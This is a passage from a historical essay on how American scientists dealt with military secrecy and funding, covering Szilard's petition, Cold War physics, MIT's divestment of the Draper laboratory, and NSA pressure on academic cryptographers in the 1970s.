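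The Franck Report argued mainly from the future security of the United States. It warned that other countries might have nuclear bombs within ten years and that American cities would make unusually good targets. It considered an international agreement the best protection, but other nations would hardly trust the United States to keep one if it had secretly built such a weapon and used it without notice. The report therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations, the wartime alliance.

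Kirstein (2001), in *False Dissenters*, shows that the Franck Report left room for an attack on Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved, and perhaps after an ultimatum. Historians often describe the report as opposing any use of the bomb. Kirstein traces this misreading to Arthur Compton, the director of the Chicago laboratory, who told Washington in a covering note that the group wanted to outlaw the bomb's use in war. Compton added that a delay would lead to more deaths.

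The Interim Committee's Scientific Panel replied on 16 June. Its members were Compton himself, Fermi, Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. They acknowledged that scientists disagreed but wrote that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". According to MR Online, they also recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon beforehand and inviting ideas for cooperation.

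The panel had answered a somewhat different question. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb’s power, ahead of Hiroshima* (2016) explains that Franck's group wanted a demonstration to impress the allies and so prepare for arms control. The panel considered whether a demonstration to the Japanese government would make it surrender. The panel could well have been right that it would not, but that would not refute Franck's argument.

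### The Chicago poll

In July, the chemist Farrington Daniels polled the Chicago scientists at Compton's suggestion. Section chiefs showed the questions to some members of their groups, one person at a time. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, Daniels (1945) reported 150 votes, which he estimated to be about two thirds of the academic staff in the sections polled.

| Option, in brief | Votes | Share |
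|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way | 23 | 15% |
| Give a "military demonstration" in Japan, then another chance to surrender before "full use" | 69 | 46% |
| Demonstrate it in America before Japanese representatives, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate it publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

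The result depends on what the 69 people who chose the second option understood "military demonstration" to mean. Kirstein notes that the phrase could mean a limited strike on a military target with few civilian deaths, but people often used it as a euphemism for bombing everything. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, added these votes to those for the first option and concluded that 61 per cent favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. Others have added them to the votes for the third option and found that 72 per cent favoured a demonstration and another chance to surrender.

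Both sums are correct. Read literally, Hiroshima could even count as the demonstration and the three days before Nagasaki as the renewed opportunity to surrender, though it is hard to believe that most of the 69 meant this. The poll does establish that only 15 per cent chose unrestricted military use and only 13 per cent ruled out military use altogether.

### Szilard's petition

Szilard wanted scientists to object on moral grounds, even if it made no difference. Those on the Manhattan Project risked only their superiors' displeasure by protesting. In his cover letter of July 4, 1945, he reminded colleagues that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for keeping silent about their country's crimes, even though Germans who protested risked their lives or liberty.

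*Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945) asked Truman not to use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". This first version gathered 59 signatures in Chicago, and Szilard rewrote it to win more support. The 17 July version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. It asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities involved even then.

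Kirstein considers the two versions "strikingly similar" because neither ruled out the bomb for ever. Neither did, but he understates the change in the request. The first asked that the bomb not be used for the time being, while the second named conditions under which it might be. One condition was that the terms for Japan be published. Truman could have claimed to meet it with the Potsdam Declaration of 26 July, which threatened Japan with destruction without mentioning an atomic bomb. Whether its terms were detailed enough is open to argument.

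The final Chicago petition had 70 signatures, including Szilard's, though some counts give 67. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the project produced uranium and plutonium, 18 people signed one related petition and at least 67 signed another, according to *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, a memoir by Gest, one of the signers. The army then stopped the petition from circulating there, on the grounds that it hinted at a usable bomb. Two Oak Ridge scientists wrote a counter-petition that accused Szilard of endangering security and claimed to speak for people with children "in the foxholes and warships of the Pacific".

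Szilard agreed to send the petition to the President through official channels, which in practice meant through people who disagreed with the Chicago objectors. He gave it to Compton on 19 July. Compton passed it to Nichols, who sent it to Groves on 25 July, the day the order to use the bombs went out. Groves kept it for a week before sending it to Stimson's office, where an assistant filed it. Accounts differ on whether Stimson was back from Europe by then, but Truman was still away and never saw the petition. An official memorandum later said that the proper authorities had already settled the matter, and that scientists had been able to express their views through the Scientific Panel.

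Groves also looked for grounds to act against Szilard. On 4 July 1945, he asked Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's science adviser, what Szilard had told him in 1943 (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*). Lindemann replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness". After the war, Groves had the petition classified as secret. In a letter to Szilard, an officer supposed that readers might otherwise infer dissension that could have slowed the work. Secrecy that was first meant to keep measurements from Germany thus kept the scientists' disagreement from Americans until 1958.

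It is less clear how much signing harmed the other signers. Officials drew up lists marking them "important" or "not important", and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says that few continued in weapons work, some because they could not get security clearance and others because they did not want to continue. Kirstein finds no evidence of a purge. Eugene Wigner, one of the most eminent signers, became research director at Oak Ridge in 1946.

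### Why Chicago objected and Los Alamos did not

By 1945 the Chicago laboratory had solved most of its technical problems, and its scientists had time to ask what would happen after the war, while Los Alamos was racing to assemble the bombs. Both laboratories knew that Germany had lost, so the difference in workload is good evidence that momentum explains why fewer scientists objected at Los Alamos.

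Another difference was that Chicago had Szilard and Franck, and a director who forwarded objections even while arguing against them. At Los Alamos, Edward Teller received the petition and asked Oppenheimer about it. Teller later said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of circulating it by arguing that scientists had no business applying political pressure. Teller also said he was ashamed of having listened. Gest cites a historian who doubts that the two men disagreed at the time. Either way, Oppenheimer was not keeping scientists out of politics, since he was himself advising the government on how to use the bomb.

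The petition never circulated at Los Alamos, so the lack of signatures is weak evidence of opinion there. Lilli Hornig, a chemist at the laboratory, heard about it and thought it was a good idea, but believed the military had already decided. Within weeks of Japan's surrender, hundreds of her colleagues had joined a political association of their own. Hiroshima must have changed some minds, but people who had been too busy to object now also had time.

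### The fight over the Atomic Energy Act

Secrecy continued after the war. The Manhattan District, the army office that ran the project, wrote to Szilard that the end of hostilities did not "in any way alter" the limits on releasing information. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have imposed heavy penalties for security breaches and let serving officers run atomic energy. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence supported it, but many younger scientists went to Washington to lobby against it. Their local groups merged into the Federation of American Scientists.

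In 1945 the scientists had been able to address only the few officials cleared to hear them, but this time they could talk to Congress and the newspapers. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill, and on 1 August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which gave control to a commission of five civilians. On Oliver's scale the scientists' response was manipulation, since they helped to rewrite the rules they would work under.

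The Act also made secrecy permanent. It classed information on atomic weapons and the production of their materials as "restricted data", whoever had discovered it, until the commission chose to release it. The maximum penalty for disclosing such data with intent to injure the United States was death. Breit had asked physicists to withhold papers, and the law could now compel them to. The new commission, which had a military committee attached to it, went on making bombs, and the international control the Federation had campaigned for never came about.

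Civilian control of atomic energy did not guarantee that civilian overseers knew basic facts about the arsenal. During the Korean War, Defense Secretary George Marshall refused to tell the congressional committee responsible for atomic energy how many nuclear weapons the country had, according to a review of Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* in the Los Angeles Review of Books.

The scientists had opposed army command more than they opposed military patronage. Galison (1988), in *Physics Between War and Peace*, finds that physicists and university administrators began planning a postwar expansion between 1943 and 1945, and that they cited national defence as one reason for it.

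## American physics and MIT in the Cold War

American physics expanded after the war, as physicists had planned during it, and most of the funding was for national security. By the late 1940s the federal government was spending about a billion dollars a year on research and development, mainly through the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that had taken over nuclear weapons from the army. Kevles explains in *Cold war and hot physics* that the Korean War raised this spending permanently.

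If the security framing of physics changed the research agenda of university physicists in the United States, it did so mainly through funding, since they were not threatened with prison camps and did most of their work without orders. Historians have argued since the 1980s about whether the agenda did change. Students and professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had the same argument in 1969, about missiles their university was helping to build.

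### Who paid, and for what

The military provided 96 per cent of the money for academic physics research in 1949 and 98 per cent in 1954, according to figures that Kaiser (2020) credits to the historian Paul Forman in *Cold War Classroom*, a lecture for an MIT history course. "Military" almost certainly includes the AEC here, because the commission was building large particle accelerators, among the most expensive equipment in physics, and its spending could hardly have fitted into the remaining 2 or 4 per cent. Kevles's phrase, "defense-related agencies", is more exact. The figures are a fair measure of how much physics depended on the security mission, but they are not evidence that the military chose the experiments.

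The agencies that funded physics often asked for little in return. The Office of Naval Research spent about half its research money on nonmilitary work, mostly at universities, according to Physics Today's *Cold War science* (2016). In 1948 the scientific advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) said that physics needed only one accelerator of a new, more powerful type, but the commission built two to protect physicists' morale. In a July 1951 memo, the AEC calculated how many accelerators to build by dividing the number of nuclear physicists who wanted to use one by five, the size of an effective team.

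This makes sense if the AEC mainly wanted to have physicists available. In 1950, Henry Smyth, a physicist and AEC commissioner, called scientific manpower a "tool of war" that the country should stockpile and ration. Three-quarters of the physicists who finished doctorates with AEC support in 1953 took jobs with the commission.

Some physicists noticed the problem at the time. White (1950), in *Research and National Security*, pointed out that the people most in demand for applied projects were often the ones best prepared for fundamental research. Phelps and Pollard (1956), in *Physics, physicists, and security*, wrote that American physicists had spent a high proportion of their working hours since the start of the war on matters related to national security.

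Refusing military work was easier for mathematicians, who needed little equipment, than for experimental physicists. The MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener had declined to join the Manhattan Project, and after Hiroshima he wrote that he did not know how to publish without helping "the strongest hands", which he did not like. Bridger (2011), in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, counts him among a handful of scientists, including Szilard, who moved into biology, medicine and other fields further from weapons. An experimental physicist who turned down both the Pentagon and the AEC had almost no other source of funding, because the National Science Foundation, the civilian agency for basic research, was founded only in 1950 and started small.

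Physicists also helped present their field as a security matter. In the 1950s, Nicholas DeWitt's studies of Soviet education led to the claim that the Soviet Union was graduating two to three times as many engineers and applied scientists a year as the United States. DeWitt had warned readers about such comparisons. His category included agriculture and health but left out science and mathematics. Kaiser finds that counting science and mathematics instead of agriculture and health cuts the Soviet lead by a factor of ten. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, the physicist I. I. Rabi, who chaired President Eisenhower's science advisory committee, urged him to use the launch as a pretext for closing the "manpower gap". Hans Bethe, a past president of the American Physical Society, repeated DeWitt's ratio without knowing where it came from.

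The campaign succeeded in September 1958, when Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about a billion dollars and restricted its aid to "defense" fields such as science, mathematics and engineering. In the Copenhagen School's terms, the physicists were among the speakers and Congress was a willing audience. American universities awarded about 500 physics doctorates in 1960 and about 1,600 in 1970, according to Optica, the optics society.

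### Masers, lasers and the distortion thesis

Forman built his case on quantum electronics, the field that produced the maser and the laser. Both devices depend on work that Einstein published in 1917, which Invention & Technology's *Amazing Light* calls the physical basis of the laser. An atom that has absorbed energy usually gives it off as light at a random moment, but passing light of the right frequency can make the atom release it at once, in step with the passing wave. If enough atoms are in the high-energy state, this process strengthens a weak signal. Masers use it to amplify microwaves, and lasers use it to amplify light.

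*Behind Quantum Electronics* (Forman, 1987) traces how military funding shaped physics research. Many physicists had learned microwave techniques by working on radar during the Second World War. Afterwards the armed services wanted equipment that worked at shorter wavelengths, so they funded university laboratories that might provide it, including the one at Columbia where Charles Townes worked. Townes, who had designed radar systems during the war, thought of the maser in 1951 while he was in Washington for a Navy-sponsored committee on these shorter wavelengths. His group had one working by 1954. It could amplify very faint signals and keep extremely accurate time, both of which were useful to the services.

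When Townes turned his research from microwaves to light, he negotiated a contract with the Air Force. In the same months, the Office of Naval Research asked him to organise a conference on the technological uses of the new effects. The organisers called its subject "quantum electronics", a name that placed the field on the border between physics and engineering.

Forman complains that military money drew physicists towards techniques and devices, and that they failed to admit it. He does not claim that any of this was bad physics. In a passage that Kaiser quotes, he wrote that they "pretended a fundamental character to their work that it scarcely had", while their patrons saw it only as a means to an end. The physicists thought they were using the armed services to pay for science, but Forman concluded that the services had used them more effectively.

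Military papers support Forman's account of what the patrons wanted. In January 1962, when the laser was less than two years old, the general in charge of the Army's missile command wrote that it might be the biggest breakthrough in weapons since the atomic bomb. Seidel (1988), in *How the Military Responded to the Laser*, shows that this attitude was widespread, and that rivalry between the services led them to move too early from exploring the laser to scaling it up. This is evidence of distortion, but the patrons were damaging their own programme, which is not quite what Forman meant.

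Secrecy also delayed the laser, which the military wanted. In 1959 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) classified a million-dollar project to build the first one, although Townes and Arthur Schawlow had already published the concept and the proposal did not mention weapons. Optics & Photonics News' *The First Time the Laser Was Classified* traces the decision to an argument between ARPA and Bell Laboratories, and finds that the classification delayed both.

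### Was there an undistorted physics?

Kevles replied that Cold War physics could not be called a distortion, because there was no undistorted physics to compare it with. He argued that physics has always had patrons and is simply whatever physicists do. He also observed that the discipline flourished and became more varied under military patronage. High-energy particle physics, which had no obvious military use, grew alongside electronics, which did.

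Kevles is right that nobody can identify a natural course for physics, but Forman's thesis doesn't need one. We can instead compare the physics that the Pentagon and the AEC funded with what a large civilian foundation, for example, would have funded in the same years. Any such counterfactual is a guess, but the foundation's agenda would probably have included fewer masers and perhaps fewer accelerators. Kevles's point about particle physics is a better objection. If patrons who wanted weapons also paid generously for the study of subatomic particles, then their money did not steer all physicists towards devices. The AEC's interest in keeping physicists available would explain why it funded work that wasn't aimed at devices.

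*Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006), an article in the history journal *Isis*, raises another objection, based on the careers of physicists in the fields on which Forman relied. Their papers show that the same people worked on military devices and on fundamental questions. The main example is Marlan Scully, who wrote extensively on the foundations of quantum physics and whose applied and basic research contributed to each other.

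Scully's case shows that a physicist could do military work and still pursue deep questions, but a study of one physicist cannot show how a whole discipline divided its time, and someone who did both so successfully was probably unusual. Scully was also born in 1939, so his career came after the period Forman covers, 1940 to 1960.

Benjamin Wilson's research, which Physics Today summarises, makes it harder to separate secret defence work from open research. In a 2015 article he argued that nonlinear optics grew out of the hope, in the early 1960s, of shooting down missiles with lasers. The field studies how intense light changes the behaviour of the material it passes through. Its founders moved easily between secret studies for defence contractors and open research at elite universities.

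If Wilson is right, a weapons problem gave rise to a field that other physicists accept as fundamental. This history doesn't fit a simple account in which military needs distorted physics, or one in which physics stayed independent of them. It may overstate the role of the weapons problem, though. Physicists at the University of Michigan doubled the frequency of a laser beam in 1961, almost as soon as a suitable laser existed, and somebody would probably have followed this up even without an interest in missile defense.

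Kaiser thinks Forman's analysis amounts to "dollar determinism" because it leaves out how money could change ideas. He proposes that it did so through larger classes, which he can partly test. Before the war, American courses in quantum mechanics spent considerable time on what the theory means. By the 1950s most of this had disappeared, although nobody had solved the puzzles. Kaiser compared graduate courses from the mid-1950s and found that those devoting about 13 per cent of their material to interpretation had 13 students on average, while those devoting less than 3 per cent had 39. A department's teaching style was unrelated to where its students later found jobs, which counts against the idea that military employers were dictating the syllabus.

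His explanation is that professors with crowded classrooms taught what they could easily mark. At Berkeley in the mid-1950s, a committee decided that a physicist working on the foundations of quantum field theory would not be "particularly valuable" to the department, because his topic did not supply enough dissertations for its many graduate students. Britain and Canada had similar growth in enrolments and similar textbooks. Western European universities faced little enrolment pressure after the war, and their textbooks kept their long philosophical sections.

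This is better evidence than a national funding share, because it compares classrooms of different sizes in one country at the same time. It is still only a correlation, and professors who liked philosophy may have attracted fewer students. Nor does it show that the patrons had no influence, since the classrooms were full partly because Congress had paid to fill them in the name of defence. The bubble burst around 1970, when 1,010 students registered with the American Institute of Physics' job placement service and employers offered 63 jobs. Two years later, Stanford's physicists started an informal seminar on "speculations in physics".

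Forman's distortion thesis therefore seems about half right. Security money did change what American physicists studied and taught, but much of the change came from the number of people it brought into physics, and it left more room for fundamental work than Forman acknowledged.

### MIT's special laboratories

Stuart Leslie's *The Cold War and American Science* (1993) extended the argument from the discipline to universities. Leslie studied MIT and Stanford and argued that military contracts shaped which departments grew, what they taught and which companies their graduates founded nearby. Stanford's engineering dean, Frederick Terman, sought military electronics contracts to turn a regional university into a leading one, an example of self-mobilisation by an administrator. Both universities were among those most involved in defence work, so Leslie's findings may not hold elsewhere. Bridger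 notes that Princeton, for example, did little weapons research.

MIT's military work was mostly in two "special laboratories" off the main campus. One was the Instrumentation Laboratory, which the engineer Charles Stark Draper had founded in the 1930s. It specialized in inertial guidance, which steers a vehicle by measuring its turns and changes of speed. The method needs no outside signal, so an enemy cannot jam it. From 1957 the laboratory designed the guidance for the Navy's submarine-launched missiles. It also used the Polaris missile's measuring unit, with minor changes, to guide the Apollo astronauts to the Moon.

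Lincoln Laboratory was founded in 1951 and worked on air defence. The Korean War had led the government to seek advice from a small group of physicists. *Scientists, security, and lessons from the cold war* (Holbrow, 2006) describes one result, a chain of more than 60 radar stations across the Arctic. By the late 1960s Lincoln had also developed a radar that could detect Viet Cong fighters through jungle foliage.

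In autumn 1969, Time's *Universities* reported that MIT had received $108 million from the Pentagon in the previous year, more than any other American university. Only $17 million of this went to research on campus, none of it secret. MIT spent $176 million on research in fiscal 1969, almost 70 per cent of it (about $120 million) at its two special laboratories. If the figures are for the same year, the Pentagon provided roughly three quarters of the laboratories' money.

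Most of the rest probably came from NASA and went to the Instrumentation Laboratory. *Draper at 25* (Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag), a history the laboratory published, puts NASA's share of the laboratory's work at over half in 1969. The Instrumentation Laboratory, which MIT later gave up, was therefore doing much more civilian work than the laboratory MIT kept.

### The research stoppage

The protest began among physicists. Murray Eden, a professor who took part, describes how it started in *March 4* (Allen, 1970). In autumn 1968, several physics graduate students having dinner at the home of one of them, Joel Feigenbaum, wondered what would happen if scientists refused to do research until the Vietnam War ended. They settled on stopping for one day. On 20 November, Feigenbaum and two others took a draft statement to a visiting professor, Kurt Gottfried, who rewrote it and found other professors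 to sign it.

The students wanted professors involved partly for their prestige, but involving them meant losing control of the event. Eden writes that many students saw the professors as "well-intentioned but timid liberals", while the professors feared damaging MIT. Provost Jerome Wiesner, formerly President Kennedy's science adviser, doubted that a single day would achieve much and recommended continuing study of the arms race instead.

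The organisers split, with the students and a few professors forming the Science Action Coordinating Committee and the other professors forming the Union of Concerned Scientists. Bunk's *Speaking Truth to Power* recounts how the professors persuaded the administration to endorse 4 March 1969 as a day of reflection, which greatly weakened the strike. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had written most of the Franck Report, was one of the speakers.

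Eden saw a deeper weakness in the plan. If university scientists stopped all basic research, they might embarrass a government but would have little economic effect, because industry would go on supplying the war, at least in the short run.

In January the students drafted an open letter to Lee DuBridge, President Nixon's new science adviser, who had suggested that universities should help the Defense Department in some way. They wanted closer ties with the departments responsible for health, housing and transport instead. The letter is contemporary evidence of the agenda some young scientists would have preferred, and the students were freer than most to say so because they had no laboratories of their own to fund.

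Objecting from the inside was no more effective. George Kistiakowsky, who had been Eisenhower's science adviser, helped design an electronic barrier for Vietnam in the hope of winding down the war. When military leaders used it for the opposite purpose, he quietly resigned. Bridger recounts that Nixon dismantled the whole science advisory system after several of his advisers publicly opposed his missile-defence and supersonic-aircraft projects.

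### The Pounds panel

The students soon concentrated on the Instrumentation Laboratory's guidance system for Poseidon, a missile that could carry several warheads and send each to a different target. They argued that such missiles would speed up the arms race. They planned a march on the laboratory for 15 April, but Draper met them in the street and invited some of them to lunch, and the march became an open-air discussion. On 21 April they asked MIT's president, Howard Johnson, to suspend all weapons research. He refused but referred the question to a panel of students, professors and laboratory staff led by William Pounds, the dean of MIT's management school.

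The panel held 20 formal meetings, and MIT accepted no new classified projects in the meantime. Draper called the process an "inquisition". The final report, in the autumn, assumed that the laboratories would stay part of MIT. It recommended that they:

- take on more domestic and social research and gradually reduce secret military work;
- refuse to develop prototype weapons, except in a "grave national emergency";
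- have closer educational links with the campus and fewer barriers of classification and clearance;
- submit to a standing committee that would advise the president on which projects to accept.

The faculty voted 450 to 11 to try this out. Such a large majority suggests that the moderates liked the position, but also that the recommendations left the difficult cases open. According to Time, everyone on the panel thought Poseidon unsuitable for a university laboratory now that it was past basic research. They disagreed about an aircraft that could take off vertically. Most members defended the project because it was far from production and might speed up travel between cities. Noam Chomsky, the linguist and antiwar writer, replied that its main use would be to put down rebellions in countries under American influence.

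Chomsky, the panel's best-known radical, refused to sign the final report. In a separate statement he said that the laboratories should not take part in offensive operations or counterinsurgency, develop actual weapons, or contribute to unilateral escalation of the arms race. *Chomsky on War Research at MIT*, though hostile to him, points out that even he proposed to restrict the laboratories' military research rather than end it or close them. Many of the student activists also wanted MIT to keep the laboratories, but to have the engineers work on something else.

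### A year of trial

In October 1969 the Executive Committee of MIT's governing body decided that it would be inappropriate to take on new obligations to design systems "intended for operational deployment as military weapons". MIT could still do research that advanced technology with defence applications. The Harvard Crimson's *M.I.T. Gives Up Control of I-Labs* later overstated the decision by describing it as a ban on military research at the Instrumentation Laboratory.

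Johnson made 1969–70 a trial year to see whether the two laboratories could serve their sponsors under this rule. In early November, 375 protesters blocked one entrance to the Instrumentation Laboratory for about three hours, until several hundred police, some with shotguns and dogs, dispersed them. A committee under the chemist John Sheehan began to vet research proposals and became known informally as the "Morals Committee". (The American Institute of Physics' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology Standing Committee on Special Laboratories records, 1969-1972* dates the faculty's vote to appoint it to May 1970, when the trial was ending, so the laboratory's history may have its sequence slightly wrong.)

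MIT's administrators agreed that Washington would have to pay for converting the laboratory to civilian work, but the Nixon administration was cutting budgets. NASA, the laboratory's main civilian customer, was nearing the end of the Apollo programme. Congress also passed the Mansfield Amendment in late 1969, which barred the Pentagon from funding research without a direct military purpose. Meanwhile, the Navy was preparing Trident, the successor to Poseidon, and the laboratory considered work on Trident's guidance system essential to its future. The vetting process delayed the guidance proposal.

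A year was not long for a staff of about 2,000 to change its speciality, and Draper did not want to change it. Still, the attempt shows how patronage can keep shaping research after the faculty change their minds. The professors had voted almost unanimously for a different agenda, but they did not control the money or the skills of the staff who would have had to carry it out.

### Where the missile work went

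In May 1970 Johnson announced that Lincoln Laboratory met the new rule and that the Instrumentation Laboratory, by then renamed after Draper, did not. MIT would keep Lincoln, whose work Albert Hill, MIT's vice president for research, described as "not so close to the hardware". It would give up Draper's laboratory in stages. Hill's team considered an employee-owned company and a sale to a defence contractor before choosing an independent non-profit corporation, which came into being on 1 July 1973.

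The Pentagon helped the laboratory separate from MIT. John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, thought the laboratory important to the department, supported the separation, and later joined the laboratory's board. The laboratory's first president, Robert Duffy, was an Air Force general who had managed missile-guidance programmes. All the government contracts passed to the new corporation, the staff kept their benefits and their access to MIT's libraries, and the board looked for a building as close to MIT as possible.

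The laboratory's missile work grew. The Navy gave it responsibility for Trident's guidance in 1971, when it was still a division of MIT, although the rule of October 1969 was supposed to prevent it from taking on new operational weapons. Morgan and colleagues write that the laboratory was "free to pursue" its missile work after it separated from MIT in 1973, but by their own dates it had taken on Trident two years earlier. Trident entered service in 1979. The laboratory also designed the guidance for the Air Force's MX, which could carry up to ten warheads, each with its own target, a capability the students had objected to in particular.

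Divestment therefore moved the military research and probably did not reduce it. It may even have helped the research, because the laboratory could now make decisions without consulting MIT and build up reserves by charging a fee on its contracts. Boston University had set a precedent in the 1950s, when government cuts led it to close its optics laboratory. Some of the staff formed the core of Itek, a company that later made cameras for spy satellites.

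MIT stopped managing missile development, and its campus remained free of classified work, but it kept a large share of its military income through Lincoln Laboratory. In 1986, MIT set up a committee to examine the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to intercept missiles from space. According to MIT News, the plan paid for a minor fraction of research on campus and a major fraction of Lincoln's programme. The committee nonetheless endorsed the Pounds panel's view of MIT's goals. In 1998, two of Lincoln's technical staff joined an outside team reviewing work for the government (MIT, 2006).

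On Oliver's scale, MIT compromised with its critics. It risked little by doing so because the Pentagon lost nothing. Had MIT tried to close the laboratory or disperse its engineers, the Pentagon would have had a reason to object, and it could have used Lincoln's budget to put pressure on MIT.

### Whether the protesters caused it

Bridger writes that massive demonstrations led to MIT's decision. Bunk warns against crediting the talks of 4 March and says the administration seriously considered forcing the laboratory out only after students began trying to storm the building later that spring.

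Force was probably not what first led MIT to consider divestment. The April march ended in conversation, and the large blockade came in November. By then the Executive Committee had adopted its rule, and Johnson had said that MIT might part with the laboratories if it could not redirect them. Threats of disruption may have weighed on him earlier, though, and the laboratory had screens over its windows before the blockade.

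Protest in the broader sense seems to have been necessary. Before March 1969 the relationship between MIT and the laboratory looked secure, and nothing else in the record explains why Johnson appointed a panel to examine it. The outcome then depended on the moderates, who cared more about secrecy and the purpose of a university than about stopping weapons. Divestment suited them but, as Time had predicted, could not satisfy the radicals, who wanted the research to end no matter who managed it.

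Comparing MIT with other universities cannot isolate the effect of antiwar protest, because protest had spread to campuses across the country. Stanford and Cornell were also separating from their military laboratories in 1969, and New York State went to court to stop Cornell from selling its laboratory to a private company. Comparing MIT's two laboratories is more useful, since the radicals wanted war research to stop at both. MIT kept the one whose work was further from finished weapons, even though the Pentagon paid for nearly all of that work.

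## Academic cryptographers and the National Security Agency

A few years after MIT gave up the Draper laboratory, some of MIT's computer scientists got into a dispute with the National Security Agency (NSA), another part of the Defense Department. The NSA intercepts and deciphers foreign governments' communications and protects those of the United States. Until the 1970s it had a near-monopoly in the United States on advanced cryptography, the science of making ciphers. Then researchers at MIT, Stanford and elsewhere began working on ciphers openly, without secret information or the agency's money. The agency tried several ways to control what they published, but the researchers largely kept their norm of open publication.

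### Public-key cryptography

A traditional cipher uses the same secret key to scramble and unscramble a message, so the two parties have to agree on a key beforehand. An embassy can send the key by courier, but a bank cannot easily do this for thousands of strangers. In 1976 Martin Hellman, an associate professor at Stanford, and his student Whitfield Diffie published a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap.

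In a toy example of the method, Alice and Bob publicly agree to use the numbers 2 and 11. Alice secretly picks 3, raises 2 to that power, divides by 11 and sends Bob the remainder, which is 8. Bob secretly picks 9, does the same calculation with it and sends Alice his remainder, which is 6. Alice then raises 6 to the power 3, Bob raises 8 to the power 9, and when they divide by 11 both get a remainder of 7. This is their shared key, which neither of them sent. An eavesdropper could work out these secret numbers by trial, but nobody knows a practical way to do it on an ordinary computer when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

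Diffie and Hellman also proposed giving each person a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT turned this idea into a working system, RSA, which *Scientific American* described in August 1977. The three researchers offered to send out their technical report and received 7,000 requests (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014). According to an internal NSA history declassified in 2009 and quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs, the agency acknowledged that Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material but still "regarded the technique as classified".

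Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, describes the agency's fears about published cryptography research. Foreign governments might adopt published ciphers that the agency could not break, learn from a paper that their own ciphers were weak, or use published work to attack American ciphers. The last fear was reasonable because cipher machines stay in service for decades. Some American equipment dated from soon after the Second World War, and the agency was designing codes to last until 2030.

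The agency also had codebreaking successes to protect. During arms-control talks in 1972, it deciphered the Soviet Union's confidential negotiating positions, which helped American diplomats win a treaty limiting anti-missile systems, according to the law-journal article *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984).

### The Meyer letter

In July 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers, received a letter from a member named J. A. Meyer. He warned that its articles and an upcoming conference might violate the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. These rules treated cipher equipment and technical data about it as munitions, so telling a foreigner about a cipher could count as exporting arms. The maximum penalty was two years in prison and a $100,000 fine.

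Meyer gave only his home address in his letter, but reporters from *Science* found out that he worked for the NSA. The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, denied that it had tried to suppress scholarly work. A Senate committee found that Meyer had written on his own initiative, but nobody at the IEEE could have known that when the letter arrived.

Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, for advice. He wrote in his memo that he had earlier tried to avoid "stepping on [the] toes" of the NSA, but its staff would not tell him which areas of research to avoid. He was apparently willing to adjust his research agenda a little, but the agency's secrecy prevented it.

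Schwartz replied three days before the conference at Cornell University on 10 October. He thought publication was legal. Hellman later recalled Schwartz adding that Stanford would defend him if the government prosecuted, but that if he lost, "we can't pay your fine and we can't go to jail for you". Schwartz advised against letting Hellman's students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig present their own papers, because they were not Stanford employees and a long court case would be harder on them than on a tenured professor. They wanted to speak anyway, but changed their minds after talking to their families. They stood on the stage while Hellman presented their work, and the government took no action.

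The papers reached their audience, but two young researchers did not give their own talks because of a threatening letter. Officially, the NSA had not sent it.

### Two secrecy orders

The government had firmer legal authority over patents. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied, through an affiliated foundation, for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, an associate professor there. Six months later, at the NSA's request, the Patent Office ordered Davida to keep the invention secret. If he disclosed its principles to anyone but federal agents, he risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Wallerstein notes that the order included no reason, duration or instructions for appealing. Engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler.

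Both cases caused an uproar in the press. The government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the other in October. Inman called the first order a bureaucratic error, because Davida's material had already appeared in print and middle managers had approved the order without a senior review. But Inman had approved the second order himself, after his senior reviewers disagreed.

### The offer to pay

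University cryptographers depended on the National Science Foundation (NSF) for much of their research money. In 1975 one of its grantees asked whether the NSA had sole authority to fund cryptography. The foundation's lawyers found no basis for such authority. Two NSA officials visited in 1977, and the foundation agreed to send them cryptography proposals for review. But it would not accept an unexplained recommendation to reject a proposal, and it reserved the right to fund whatever it liked. Pierce writes that the NSA had thereby "acquired control" of the foundation's cryptography funding, which seems too strong.

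The arrangement faced a test in the summer of 1980, when Inman wrote letters to the foundation about proposals from Adleman and Rivest. He said that openly publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that the two men contact the NSA about funding. In public he gave a milder explanation, saying that the proposals had looked like good first projects for the agency's own grants programme.

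The foundation told Adleman that it would not pay for parts of his research, and a day later Inman telephoned to offer the agency's money. Adleman refused because he feared that the agency would classify his results, and he complained to the press. After officials at White House level decided that the foundation and the agency would both fund cryptography, the foundation gave him his grant in December.

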